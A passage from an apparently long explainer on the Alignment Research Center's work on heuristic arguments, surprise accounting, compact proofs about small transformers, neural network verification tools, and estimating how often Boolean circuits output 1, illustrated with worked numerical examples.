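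Lange begins with a striking feature of a result, which here is that sixteen different numbers have a common divisor. A proof explains this if it derives the divisor from something else the numbers share, as the second proof does with even spacing. If the only proofs went case by case, the theorem would be a mathematical coincidence, even though it could not have been false. By this standard Chebyshev's bias is not a coincidence, because the squares of primes account for the races with divisors 3, 4 and 8 alike. The weakness of this account is that there is nothing to explain until people find some feature striking.

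Some philosophers doubt that proofs explain anything by themselves. Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued in 1987 that whether a proof explains something depends on what someone wants to know. A person who asks why 456654 is a multiple of 37 may be satisfied to see it written as 37 × 12342.

ARC wants a program to judge explanations that are too long for anyone to read, so it cannot leave the judgment to an audience. None of the three positive accounts gives a program enough to make that judgment. Lange's comes closest, because "striking" can be replaced by "improbable on default assumptions", which an estimator can compute.

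### When a coincidence needs a reason

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has asked why mathematicians believe unproved statements. One answer is a no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Gowers applies this to the digits of pi. If the digit 7 became rare after the first million places, that would be an outrageous coincidence. Nobody can see a reason for it, so we should expect that it doesn't happen.

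ARC mostly uses the principle in the other direction. It starts from a coincidence that has already happened, such as a network behaving well on every input anyone has tried, and infers that there is a reason for it. ARC adds that the reason should be short enough to write down and that a program should be able to check it.

The word "outrageous" excludes many facts. Christiano and colleagues estimate a 63% chance that some 256-bit input makes SHA-256, a function that scrambles data for cryptography, output only zeros. Neither outcome would need an explanation. The number e^π − π is 19.9991, very close to 20. About one number in 550 lies that close to an integer, and there are many simple expressions to try, so for years this was a standard example of a coincidence. In 2023 someone noticed that an infinite sum equal to exactly 1 has (8π − 2)e^(−π) as its first and by far its largest term.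 This makes e^π nearly 8π − 2. Since 7π is nearly 22, 8π − 2 is nearly π + 20. The first of these approximations now has a reason, and the second is the familiar approximation of π by 22/7. A judgment that something is a coincidence is therefore as open to revision as any other heuristic judgment.

ARC's version of the principle for an estimator is a soundness condition, which requires that every true statement stay heuristically plausible however many valid arguments the estimator receives. An estimator that came to assign a false statement a probability near 1 would violate this condition, because it would assign the statement's true negation a probability near 0.

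Taken literally, the condition is too strong. Gregory Chaitin defined a number Ω as the probability that a randomly generated computer program eventually stops. Each of its binary digits has a definite value, but any fixed set of axioms determines only finitely many of them, and no program much shorter than n bits can print the first n. Let w be the correct list of its first 1,000 digits. The statement "Ω begins with w" is true, but an estimator can do no better than treat the digits as coin flips, which gives the statement a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and no brief argument will raise it.

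There is no outrageous coincidence here, because w takes 1,000 bits to write and exactly one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists has to be correct. The condition should therefore weigh a statement's improbability against its length, and require a reason only when a short statement is true despite being extremely improbable. A network's weights also contain accidents left over from their random starting values. An explanation can list these accidents if it is as long as the network.

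In 2025 ARC posed a version of the principle that is precise enough to prove or disprove. Let C be a reversible circuit that maps 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings, where reversible means that different inputs always give different outputs. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and a random circuit should send about one in 2ⁿ of them to an output that also ends in n zeros. The expected number of violations is therefore 2ⁿ, and the chance of having none is about e^(−2ⁿ). The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program V that takes a circuit C and a string π and meets two conditions. First, for every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C such that V accepts C and π. Second, for at least 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no π.

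V is weaker than a proof checker, since it may accept some circuits that lack the property. If it never accepted such circuits, π would be a short proof of the property, and few theorists expect every circuit with the property to have a short proof. If every such circuit did have one, the conjecture would follow immediately.

Even if the conjecture is true, the reason may be impossible to find. Someone could design a circuit to have property P and then scramble it so thoroughly that nobody else can tell. The original design and the scrambling key would still provide a short reason why P holds, but only to someone who has them. Expecting people to find the explanations of trained networks therefore requires a further assumption.

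David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very skeptical of the plan. He objected that some phenomena in a network have no real explanation. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" only because the words occur together in its training text. If ARC accepts such facts, it needs a rule for which facts can go unexplained. Without one, it could also accept "the model behaves well when asked" as a fact without a reason. A colleague who was still at ARC agreed that explaining everything was a daunting aim, but thought it worth pursuing.

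ARC responded in 2026 by dropping the exceptions for pure computation. If nothing in a system depends on outside data, ARC now expects to explain all of its learned structure, and only facts about the data may go unexplained. This position is bolder and easier to refute, since a single network in a fully specified setting would count against it if every attempt to explain the network failed.

### How much surprise is left

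The two proofs about the calculator show why explanation has to come in degrees. Dividing all sixteen numbers proves the theorem, but it replaces one fact with sixteen, each as unexplained as the original. Similarly, if a circuit with n inputs always outputs 1, checking every combination of inputs proves this but leaves 2ⁿ unexplained facts in place of one.

ARC's proposal is to score an explanation π of a fact φ by

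$$\log_2 G(\varphi \mid \pi) - |\pi|$$

where G(φ | π) is the probability that the estimator gives to φ after receiving π, and |π| is the length of π in bits. The first term is 0 when π makes the fact certain and very negative when the fact still looks improbable. With the sign reversed, the score is what the Alignment Research Center calls total surprise. It adds the surprise that remains once we have the explanation to the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning how often it "just worked out" for no apparent reason.

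On default assumptions, a number has a 1/37 chance of being a multiple of 37, so each multiple carries 5.2 bits of surprise, and all sixteen carry 83.4 bits. Dividing 1,000 by 37 leaves remainder 1 because 37 divides 999, which is another 5.2-bit surprise. Given that fact, typing a line in either direction produces the same remainder, so only eight of the sixteen facts are separate. The full explanation uses the even spacing of the digits on the keypad and the fact that 37 divides 111. No other divisibility fact about 37 is needed, because 999 and 222 are both multiples of 111.

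| Explanation | Length, in bits of surprise | log₂ G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −83.4 | −83.4 |
| Dividing all sixteen numbers | 83.4 | 0 | −83.4 |
| 37 divides 999 | 5.2 | −41.7 | −46.9 |
| 37 divides 111, and the digits are evenly spaced | 5.2 | 0 | −5.2 |

Exhaustive division shifts the surprise from the result to the proof without reducing the total. The partial explanation scores much better than this complete proof, even though it proves nothing about any of the sixteen numbers.

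The Alignment Research Center's example is a circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been FALSE, which gives 256 bits of surprise. The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and lowers the total, the length of the explanation plus the remaining surprise, to 107.25 bits. The top and bottom halves of the circuit also place their NOT gates in a related pattern. Describing the pattern takes 15 bits and removes just over 15 bits of surprise, for a total of 107.17. Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Stating this takes another 7 bits and completes the explanation. The bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half, so one of them must be TRUE, and the total falls to 23 bits.

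The middle step barely improves the score, but the last step would be useless without it. A search that kept only large improvements would have stopped at the OR gate. We can at least tell when to stop by comparing the remaining surprise with the effort that went into producing the behavior. Here 23 bits of surprise remain, and the circuit's designer made about 23 bits of choices by picking the top half at random and making the bottom half its negation. We therefore have no reason to expect a better explanation. By the same standard, if a network has only memorized a list of unrelated facts, the list is a good enough explanation.

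The score is only a first attempt at a definition, and one of its defects is that it depends on how we measure length. The last explanation in the table takes several hundred bits to write out in ordinary text, so by that measure it would score worse than no explanation at all. The table avoids this by counting only the steps that happen to work out, but nobody has stated a general rule for counting them.

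The score must penalize running time as well as length, or the estimator must be unable to carry out exhaustive checks by itself. Otherwise, the very short instruction "Divide all sixteen numbers" would lead the estimator to assign the theorem probability 1, and the exhaustive check would count as an excellent explanation.

Anything that makes the fact look more probable also raises the score, including a one-sided choice of arguments. Suppose we want to explain why remainder 3 is ahead at a particular x. An explanation that lists only the waves pushing it upward there could score higher than one that lists them all.

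## Proving that a small transformer finds the largest of four numbers

Leaving out inconvenient facts can improve an explanation's score, but it cannot make a proof overstate a network's performance. Once someone has proved that a network's accuracy is at least 95%, no later argument can show that it is lower. The obvious way to prove something about a network is to run it on every possible input, but this takes a lot of computation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether people who understand how a network works can prove nearly as much with far less computation. ARC funded the project.

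### A network that picks the largest number

The network is a single-layer transformer with 8,320 parameters, a small version of the kind of network behind today's language models. It takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, using fewer than 2.5% of the sequences for each. On average, the networks get 99.92% of all sequences right.

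All 151 networks work in much the same way. The network gives each of the four numbers a score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + e^{s_3} + e^{s_4}}$$

Adding 1 to a number raises its score by about 1.24, almost regardless of its position and the other numbers, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller. In the sequence 40, 12, 39, 7, the 40 gets about 77% of the weight and the 39 gets nearly all the rest. Each number then adds to the output for its own value in proportion to its weight, and the network's answer is the value with the highest output. This copying step is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and fewer than one sequence in 5,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The last number also affects the output by a direct path, but too weakly to matter much.

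### Shorter proofs with weaker bounds

Each proof has two parts. People first prove that a certain program C never overestimates a network's accuracy Y, whatever its weights θ are:

$$C(\theta) \le Y$$

They then run C on the weights of an actual network. The run makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure length by counting arithmetic operations. They compared 102 versions of C, of which these are six:

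| How the proof works | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, taking every worst case separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with simplified scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same simplifications, with cruder error bounds | 2²² | 0.0003% |

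Checking combinations of three numbers takes about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. This works because the network averages the contributions of its four inputs. For example, if the network finds the 40 in every sequence that ends in 7 and otherwise contains only 40s, 7s and 12s, and still finds it when 39s replace the 12s, it must also find the 40 in 40, 12, 39, 7. The proof therefore only has to check each combination of the largest number, the last number and one other. The proven accuracy is lower because the proof counts a sequence as wrong whenever the network might get any of the corresponding simpler sequences wrong.

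The computation saved grows with the number of inputs. For networks that find the largest of twenty numbers, running every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The proof by threes still guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average and takes less than two minutes.

To work with only pairs of numbers, the proof has to use more of the mechanism. Since a number's score depends almost entirely on its size, the proof can group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for that group. It counts a sequence as a failure if another number is too close to the largest without equaling it.

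Taking each worst case separately can combine situations that never occur together. For example, y + (−y) is always 0, but if y lies between 0 and 10, adding the separate minimums of y and −y gives 0 + (−10) = −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average of one term into the other before finding the minimums. This works well when the term varies little around its average, and they knew from studying the network that it does. The correction raises the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

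The other simplifications don't shorten the proof for a model of this size. They reduce the work on the scores and the direct path, but the proof still has to multiply out the table that describes copying, and nobody found a shorter way to do that. Only the first three rows of the results table therefore show a real trade between length and accuracy.

There is some evidence that a more accurate understanding gives a better bound. One set of proofs assumes that a single pattern accounts for all the scores. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tends to be tighter for networks where this assumption is closer to true, and the fit explains about 41% of the variation. Across all the proofs the trend reverses, because proofs that use more understanding also leave out more of the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations, with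 tightness as the measure of accuracy and length as the measure of simplicity.

These proofs also treat the weights as exact real numbers, while a computer rounds at every step. Gross and colleagues leave accounting for rounding errors to later work.

### How noise ruins a bound

The scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the network scores. This table is the product of four matrices, and the network does not store it. Its strongest pattern, a single row of rising values repeated 64 times, is about 620 times as strong as the next. Someone writing a short proof can keep the strongest patterns and try to bound the rest without multiplying out the whole table.

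For the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the remainder changes the difference between two scores in a row by less than 1.85. On the scale of this table, adding 1 to a number raises its score by about 7, so the true error is about a quarter of a step. The bounds are much larger:

| How to bound the remainder | Bound | In steps of one number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
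| Remove the two strongest patterns from each matrix, then bound only the last multiplication | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the strengths of each matrix's strongest remaining pattern | 43 | 6 |
| Bound every multiplication in turn | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

With a bound of 97, a proof cannot rule out that noise makes the network prefer a number 14 smaller than the largest. The largest number exceeds all the others by at least 14 in only about 39% of sequences. A proof that bounds every multiplication in turn guarantees 29% accuracy for this network, compared with 64% for a proof that bounds only the last. The bound of 2,732 is useless because the numbers span only 63 steps.

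The bounds are so loose because of the way errors add up. Take 10,000 errors, each equal to +ε or −ε. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 10,000ε. If the signs are unrelated, the variances add up instead, and the typical size of the sum is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times \varepsilon^2} = 100\,\varepsilon$$

The chance that the sum exceeds 500ε in either direction is then less than one in a million. A proof has to allow for a sum of 10,000ε unless it can rule out that all the errors have the same sign. For one input we could add up the errors, but they change with the input, and there are too many inputs to check. A heuristic argument presumes that the errors are independent and uses 100ε.

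The gap between the worst-case error and the typical error widens with depth. If every value in a layer adds up 10,000 errors from the layer before, the worst case grows 100 times as much as the typical case at each layer, so after three layers it is a million times larger.

The presumption can also fail badly. If each pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.01, the typical sum is about 1,000ε, ten times the heuristic estimate. No one would notice such a weak correlation by looking at a few of the errors. The proof's larger allowance covers this case, but the heuristic estimate stays too low until someone finds the correlation and revises it.

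### An estimate in place of a bound

While visiting ARC, Gabriel Wu wrote *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), which gives a heuristic argument for a network of the same design. This network takes ten different numbers from 1 to 64. Wu estimated the network's soft accuracy, the average probability it assigns to the right answer.

Wu considers each possible largest number separately. The program calculates the distribution of the scores exactly, except that it divides every distribution into ten equal bins and keeps only the average of each. It then converts the scores into weights. The weights are related because the same scores appear in the numerator and denominator of every weight, but Wu treats the terms as independent. Wu assumes independence again when adding up the contributions to each output. The calculation takes about three seconds.

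For a thoroughly trained network, the heuristic estimate is 0.99992 and the true value is 0.99990. The closest comparison is a proof by threes for networks that take ten numbers, which guarantees 91.4% accuracy when the networks' average accuracy is 99.88%. However, that proof concerns ordinary accuracy, and its inputs may contain repeated numbers. The Alignment Research Center attributes the heuristic argument's advantage to approximating the error terms instead of bounding them.

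That near-perfect estimate is weak evidence, since a guess of 1 would have been off by only 0.0001. A harder test used 100 copies of the network with random noise added to every weight. The estimates were 2.5 percentage points too high on average, and overestimates are the dangerous kind of error when certifying a network. Using more bins lowered the estimates. To find the true values, Wu ran each copy on 10,000 random inputs, which typically gives an error of half a percentage point or less. Sampling was therefore more accurate than the heuristic argument, but it doesn't explain the result.

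Wu also had not counted how much surprise the argument leaves, but strongly suspected that the total exceeded the limit for a network of this size. Hilton explains that ARC uses this count to decide whether it fully understands a network. A heuristic argument can therefore give good estimates for a network with thousands of parameters, even though the largest network ARC fully understands has 32.

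### Why large networks may lack short proofs

Several different obstacles stand in the way of proofs about large networks, and only some of them are theorems.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of a network is NP-complete. Each unit in the networks it studied either passes its input on or, if the input is negative, outputs zero, so n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. An input that triggers a violation is a short proof that the network lacks a property, but there may be no comparably short proof that a network has one. If there always were, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which few theorists expect.

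This theorem covers the hardest networks anyone could construct, and a trained network may be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 units, built as prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They showed, for example, that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. They did not have to check most of the 2³⁰⁰ cases separately.

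The Alignment Research Center judges that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable in the long run, because a proof must rule out too many accidental interactions. It compares this difficulty with the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. By default, we should expect two halvings on average after each tripling, so the numbers should shrink by about a quarter each time. This is a good reason to believe the conjecture but not a proof, and natural generalizations of the problem are undecidable.

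A network could easily have a property with a short explanation but no known short proof. Suppose it computes SHA-256 on 128-bit inputs and raises an alarm if the result is all zeros. There are 2¹²⁸ inputs, and each has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros if the function behaves randomly, so we should expect the alarm never to sound. As far as anyone knows, a proof would have to try nearly all the inputs.

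But this network is artificial, and ARC has not proved that ordinary trained networks are like it. The experiments with four numbers do not settle the question either, because some of the apparent effect of noise came from crude methods. A better method reduced the bound from 2,732 to 5.67.

Scrambled programs raise a different problem. A short proof may exist, but only someone with the scrambling key can find it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can undo the best scrambling. Training might produce networks this obscure, but that is speculation. If it does, heuristic arguments would be as hard to find as proofs, and ARC hopes to avoid the problem by following the network through training.

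Finally, some behavior depends on the world outside the network. In the four-number task, the input distribution and the right answer both have mathematical definitions. But nobody has a formal definition of a harmful reply or of the messages that people will send to a chatbot. A proof can only establish what someone has stated formally, so this limit would remain even if all proofs were short.

Researchers sometimes replace the real world with a formal model. In one set of test problems in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a network estimates the distance to a vehicle from a camera image. A second network generates the images, and the verifier examines the two networks together, so any guarantee covers only images that the second network can generate.

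### What verifiers could do in 2026

Most network verifiers take one input, such as a photograph, and try to prove that no small change to it alters the network's answer. This is a narrower question than the network's overall accuracy. Verifiers usually calculate upper and lower limits for every value in the network. When the limits are too loose, they divide the problem into cases and try again.

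Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition, which allowed at most six hours for each set of problems. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but its problems ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, so its size is a poor guide to how hard they were. The transformers were much smaller. Their designers reduced them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify, and these smaller versions classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

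Rounding matters in practice too. Earlier rules could count two tools as correct even when one proved that no counterexample existed and the other submitted one that met the conditions only within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules in 2026, but acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how a particular computer does the arithmetic.

Other researchers have combined verifiers with interpretability. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that find the part of a vision network responsible for a behavior and prove that this part agrees with the whole network over a continuous region of inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines the simpler networks that researchers train to stand in for parts of a language model. It bounds how far these stand-ins can depart from GPT-2, one layer at a time,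 when words are replaced with synonyms. The discrepancy was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones.

Retraining a stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proven discrepancy by about 90%, but only two or three of its twenty most active features provably stayed among the top twenty. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 itself, which changes its predicted next word for 21% of the smallest rewordings. Their verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. They hope to link the proofs for separate layers, but the regions they can verify are still too small, by a factor of five in one layer they measured.

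Compact proofs have also been used for tasks other than finding the largest of four numbers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) analyzes a network that adds numbers the way hours add on a clock. Its neurons together approximate an integral with a known value, so one formula can replace a long sum over neurons. Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied compact proofs to networks that learn the multiplication tables of groups in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). A more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for proofs of the same length.

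Until recently, people had to write the theorem behind each compact proof by hand for every kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general recipe. It starts from a crosscoder, which is a trained summary of a model's internal activity across many layers. The error εₗ after layer l obeys

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and δₗ is the new error it adds. If every K is 2, an error in the first layer can be about a thousand times larger ten layers later. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the recipe gives meaningful bounds within certain single layers but none for the model as a whole.

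### Proofs written by AI

The Alignment Research Center's pessimistic view of proofs could be out of date. The center published it in June 2024, alongside the work of Gross and colleagues, and AI systems now write and check proofs far longer than most people would attempt.

We don't have to trust the system that writes a proof, because a checker rejects any invalid step. An estimator lacks this protection, because someone can bias its estimates by choosing which valid arguments to give it.

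If no short proof exists, better search won't find one, and running the network on every possible input soon becomes impossible as the sequences get longer. A billion machines that each performed 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 11 billion years to run a network on every sequence of twenty numbers. The two-minute proof was possible only because the network had structure that made the rest of the brute-force operations unnecessary.

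AI could still help people find such structure, and could write the general theorems that people used to write by hand. Ladner and Althoff already used AI to run their experiments and to translate their theorems into Lean, a proof-checking language. Using AI this way may move the practical limit a long way, but no one knows how far, because no one has determined how much of the looseness in today's bounds is unavoidable.

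## Estimating how often a Boolean circuit outputs 1

In every case so far, people have decided which relations an estimate should take into account and how to combine them. Christiano and colleagues want a program that does the combining, and they proposed Boolean circuits as a simple setting for finding one. A Boolean circuit takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and passes them through gates such as AND, OR and XOR (which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ). The last gate's value is the circuit's output. The problem is to estimate how often the circuit outputs 1 when every input is a fair coin flip.

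Logicians have long asked whether a Boolean circuit outputs 1 on every input. Here the task is to estimate how likely it is to output 1. Circuits contain no quantifiers like "all" or "some", which would complicate the estimate. Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to propositional logic, which logicians formalized on the way to richer systems. They doubt that anyone who can't produce coherent estimates for circuits could do so for the statements in a complicated argument.

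### A circuit with three inputs

The circuit below computes the same function as the paper's example and gives the same estimate. The middle column assumes that each gate's two inputs are independent.

| Gate | Estimated chance of 1 | Actual chance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = z₁ OR z₂ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| b = z₂ OR z₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| x = z₁ XOR z₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| c = a AND x | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| d = b AND x | 3/8 | 3/8 |
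| output = c XOR d | 30/64 | 16/64 |

For an AND gate, we multiply the chances that its two inputs are 1. An XOR gate outputs 1 when one input is 1 and the other is 0, so the last line is 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64. If we try all eight combinations of inputs, the circuit outputs 1 only for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the exact chance is 2/8, or 16/64.

The whole error comes from the last gate. Both c and d require x to be 1, so they tend to be 1 together. This happens 16/64 of the time, while independence predicts 9/64. Since

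$$\mathbb{P}(c \text{ XOR } d) = \mathbb{P}(c) + \mathbb{P}(d) - 2\,\mathbb{P}(c \text{ and } d)$$

the missing 7/64 counts twice and makes the estimate 14/64 too high.

To repair the estimate, we have to point out that c and d share the input x. We then hold x fixed before presuming independence. If x is 0, the output is 0. If x is 1, the output is a XOR b, which is 1 with an estimated chance of 3/8. The new estimate is 1/2 × 3/8 = 12/64, which is much closer but now too low.

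Next, someone notices that a and b share z₂. When z₂ is 1, both a and b are 1 and the output is 0. When z₂ is 0, a equals z₁ and b equals z₃, and by default these differ half the time. The estimate becomes 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 8/64. Finally, they notice that x is 1 exactly when z₁ and z₃ differ, so the last 1/2 becomes 1 and the estimate becomes 16/64, which is correct.

The step from 12/64 to 8/64 moved the estimate away from the truth, although the observation about z₂ is valid. It accounted for one relation but not yet for another that shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. The sum A + B + C of three unknown numbers, each +1 or −1, roughly shows how often this happens. Learning A lowers the average squared error from 3 to 2, but in the quarter of cases where B and C both have the opposite sign to A, the estimate is then off by 2 instead of 1. Christiano and colleagues therefore do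 not require every valid argument to improve an estimate.

### The six properties

They do ask for these:

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Constant expectations | The estimate of 7 is 7, whatever the arguments. |
| Linearity | If the estimates of X and Y are 3 and 4, the estimate of 2X + Y is 10. |
| Respect for proofs | After an argument based on a proof that X² ≥ 0, no further argument can make the estimate of X² negative. |
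| Independence of irrelevant arguments | Computing a digit of pi does not change the estimate for the circuit. |
| Invariance to repetition and rearrangement | Pointing out the shared input x twice still gives 12/64. |
| Presumption of independence | If two gates output 1 with chances 1/2 and 3/4 and nobody has related them, their AND gets 3/8. |

Two of the six properties are informal, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think that two quantities are related. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* points out that the property about constants covers the number 2 but not the expression 2 · 2, which an estimator may get wrong until someone supplies the calculation. Linearity and respect for proofs together imply that if two quantities are provably equal, some argument will force the estimator to give them the same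 value.

Guessing the midpoint of the best proven bounds violates linearity. Say the best proven bounds on the probability of each of two events are 0 and 1, but the events provably never happen together. The sum of their probabilities then also lies between 0 and 1. The midpoint rule estimates 1/2 for each event and 1/2 for the sum, but linearity requires the estimate for the sum to be 1. The estimates can be inconsistent because the rule computes each one separately, from the bounds on that quantity alone.

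Since an estimator could have all six properties and still be unreasonable, Christiano and colleagues also propose a test. Take a quantity Y for which a convincing informal argument gives the value μ. The estimator passes if there is a formal version π of that argument such that

$$G(Y \mid \pi, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n) \approx \mu$$

for every further set of arguments, including sets that someone has chosen to mislead. An example is the chance that SHA-256 turns a random input into all zeros, which the informal argument puts at 2⁻²⁵⁶. Small details of the function can shift this by a comparable amount. A valid argument that shifted it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major discovery in code-breaking, so an estimator that someone can push that far has probably accepted a bad argument. Because anyone could pass a fixed list of such tests by storing the answers, they planned to keep a large set of test cases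 private.

### Merging arguments

In the three-input circuit, each observation refined the one before. Merging arguments is harder when they estimate the same quantity from different information. For example, one estimate of the total weight of all round trips in a network uses the edges leaving each point, and another uses the edges entering it. Christiano and colleagues multiplied these two estimates and divided by the naive one. A closely related quantity, the permanent, can be checked by hand for a small square table of numbers. It is calculated by taking every way to choose one entry from each row with no two in the same column, multiplying the entries in each choice, and adding the products. If each row lists the edges leaving a point, every choice gives each point one edge out and one edge in, as a round trip does, though the edges may form several separate loops.

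Take the table

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its permanent is 1 × 6 + 2 × 3 = 12. There are two products to add, each of two entries. If we treat every entry as a random pick from the whole table, whose average is 3, the estimate is 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. Picking one random entry from each row gives 2 × 1.5 × 4.5 = 13.5, and one from each column gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. Knowing about the rows multiplies the naive estimate by 3/4, and knowing about the columns multiplies it by 8/9. If the two corrections are independent, we should apply both:

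$$18 \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{8}{9} = \frac{13.5 \times 16}{18} = 12$$

The answer is exact because this is a multiplication table, with 1 and 3 down the side and 1 and 2 along the top, so the row and column effects are separate. Averaging 13.5 and 16 would have given 14.75. For other tables, the answer is only an estimate. When a network's edges have both positive and negative weights, the two kinds of round trip need separate estimates, and the estimated difference between them can be badly wrong if they nearly cancel.

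Merging also lets whoever selects the arguments bias the estimate. Someone who wants the three-input circuit to seem unlikely to output 1 can mention only the shared inputs x and z₂, which leaves the estimate at 8/64, half the true value. The error can grow with more terms. A sum of a million numbers that are +1 or −1 without any pattern typically lies within a thousand or so of zero, but revealing only the positive terms raises the estimate to about 500,000.

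Proven limits on the answer do not solve this problem. Christiano and colleagues consider an infinite sum of terms f(n)/n^{2/3}, where each f(n) is +1 or −1, and clip its long-run value to between −1 and +1. The sum's variance is only about 3.6, so if someone reveals terms that add up to −100, the remaining terms almost certainly cannot compensate, and the estimate must be close to −1. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, so an opponent can always reveal enough of them to bring the total to +100 and the estimate close to +1. The two can go on alternating forever.

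A person in this situation would ask who chose the arguments and why they had found nothing stronger. An estimator can't ask this because it receives only the arguments. In 2024, ARC still counted how to merge arguments and how to handle hand-picked ones among its open problems. Penalizing an argument for every computation it contains, as ARC's surprise accounting does, would help people search for good arguments, but a bad one could still mislead the estimator.

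### Deduction and sampling

One kind of argument about the total weight of all round trips exhibits a single trip and computes its weight. If the trip weighs 36 and the estimator had assumed 10, the estimate of the total should rise by 26. A mechanistic estimator works by deduction, so it leaves its estimates for the other trips unchanged, while sampling would raise those too. Similarly, suppose default reasoning predicts that a Boolean circuit with n input bits has an average output of 0, but a hundred checked inputs all give 1. The mechanistic estimate is then 100/2ⁿ, while sampling gives 1.

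Sampling does not always do better than a mechanistic estimate, though it seems the more sensible method in that example. Another example assigns a whole number the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So 10 = 2 × 5 gets +1, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 gets −1. The task is to estimate the sum of these values up to one million. There is no obvious reason for either sign to be more common, so the default estimate is 0. Among the first hundred numbers, 49 have the value +1 and 51 have −1, which changes the mechanistic estimate to −2. Extrapolating from those hundred gives −20,000. The true sum is −530. Choosing the hundred numbers at random would not have helped, since the typical error would be about 100,000. If someone checked only a hundred numbers with the value +1, the mechanistic estimate would be +100, while extrapolation would give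 one million.

The running total of these values also shows how observation can mislead. From 2 onward it stays at or below zero for hundreds of millions of steps, and in 1919 George Pólya conjectured that it always does, but it becomes positive at 906,150,257. The total tends to be negative because, by a formula involving the Riemann zeta function, it oscillates around an average of about −0.68√N, much as in Chebyshev's bias. At one million, that average is about −685. A mechanistic estimator should change its estimate to −685 when given this argument, not because the totals so far have been negative.

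Christiano and colleagues explain the difference between deduction and sampling by analogy with cause and effect. A circuit's definition implies facts about its structure, and these facts make it output 1 more or less often. Deduction works forward from the definition, while sampling starts from the outputs and infers that some such fact exists without identifying it. In deduction, the size of a revision therefore depends only on how far the observed value is from the expected one. In sampling, it also depends on how many values we have already seen and how we chose them.

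An estimate can avoid random numbers, as proofs do, without being mechanistic. Instead of sampling inputs at random, a program can run the circuit on a fixed list of inputs that only looks random. Cryptographers strongly believe that some such lists give good estimates for every circuit, but running the circuit on them explains no more than running it on random inputs.

An estimator can run the circuit and still be mechanistic, so forbidding this would be too strict. The Alignment Research Center describes a circuit with 100 inputs whose output depends only on the first ten. Once an argument has established this, an estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of those ten inputs and find, say, that 49% of them give 1. The result is a deduction, because nothing else can affect the output. Without the argument, the same runs would be a sample. The estimate is mechanistic because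 the argument justifies ignoring the other inputs, and a ban on certain operations can't capture that. The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so it suggested checking for random or pseudorandom sampling as a simple test, but said that the test was not entirely correct.

### Tracking correlations

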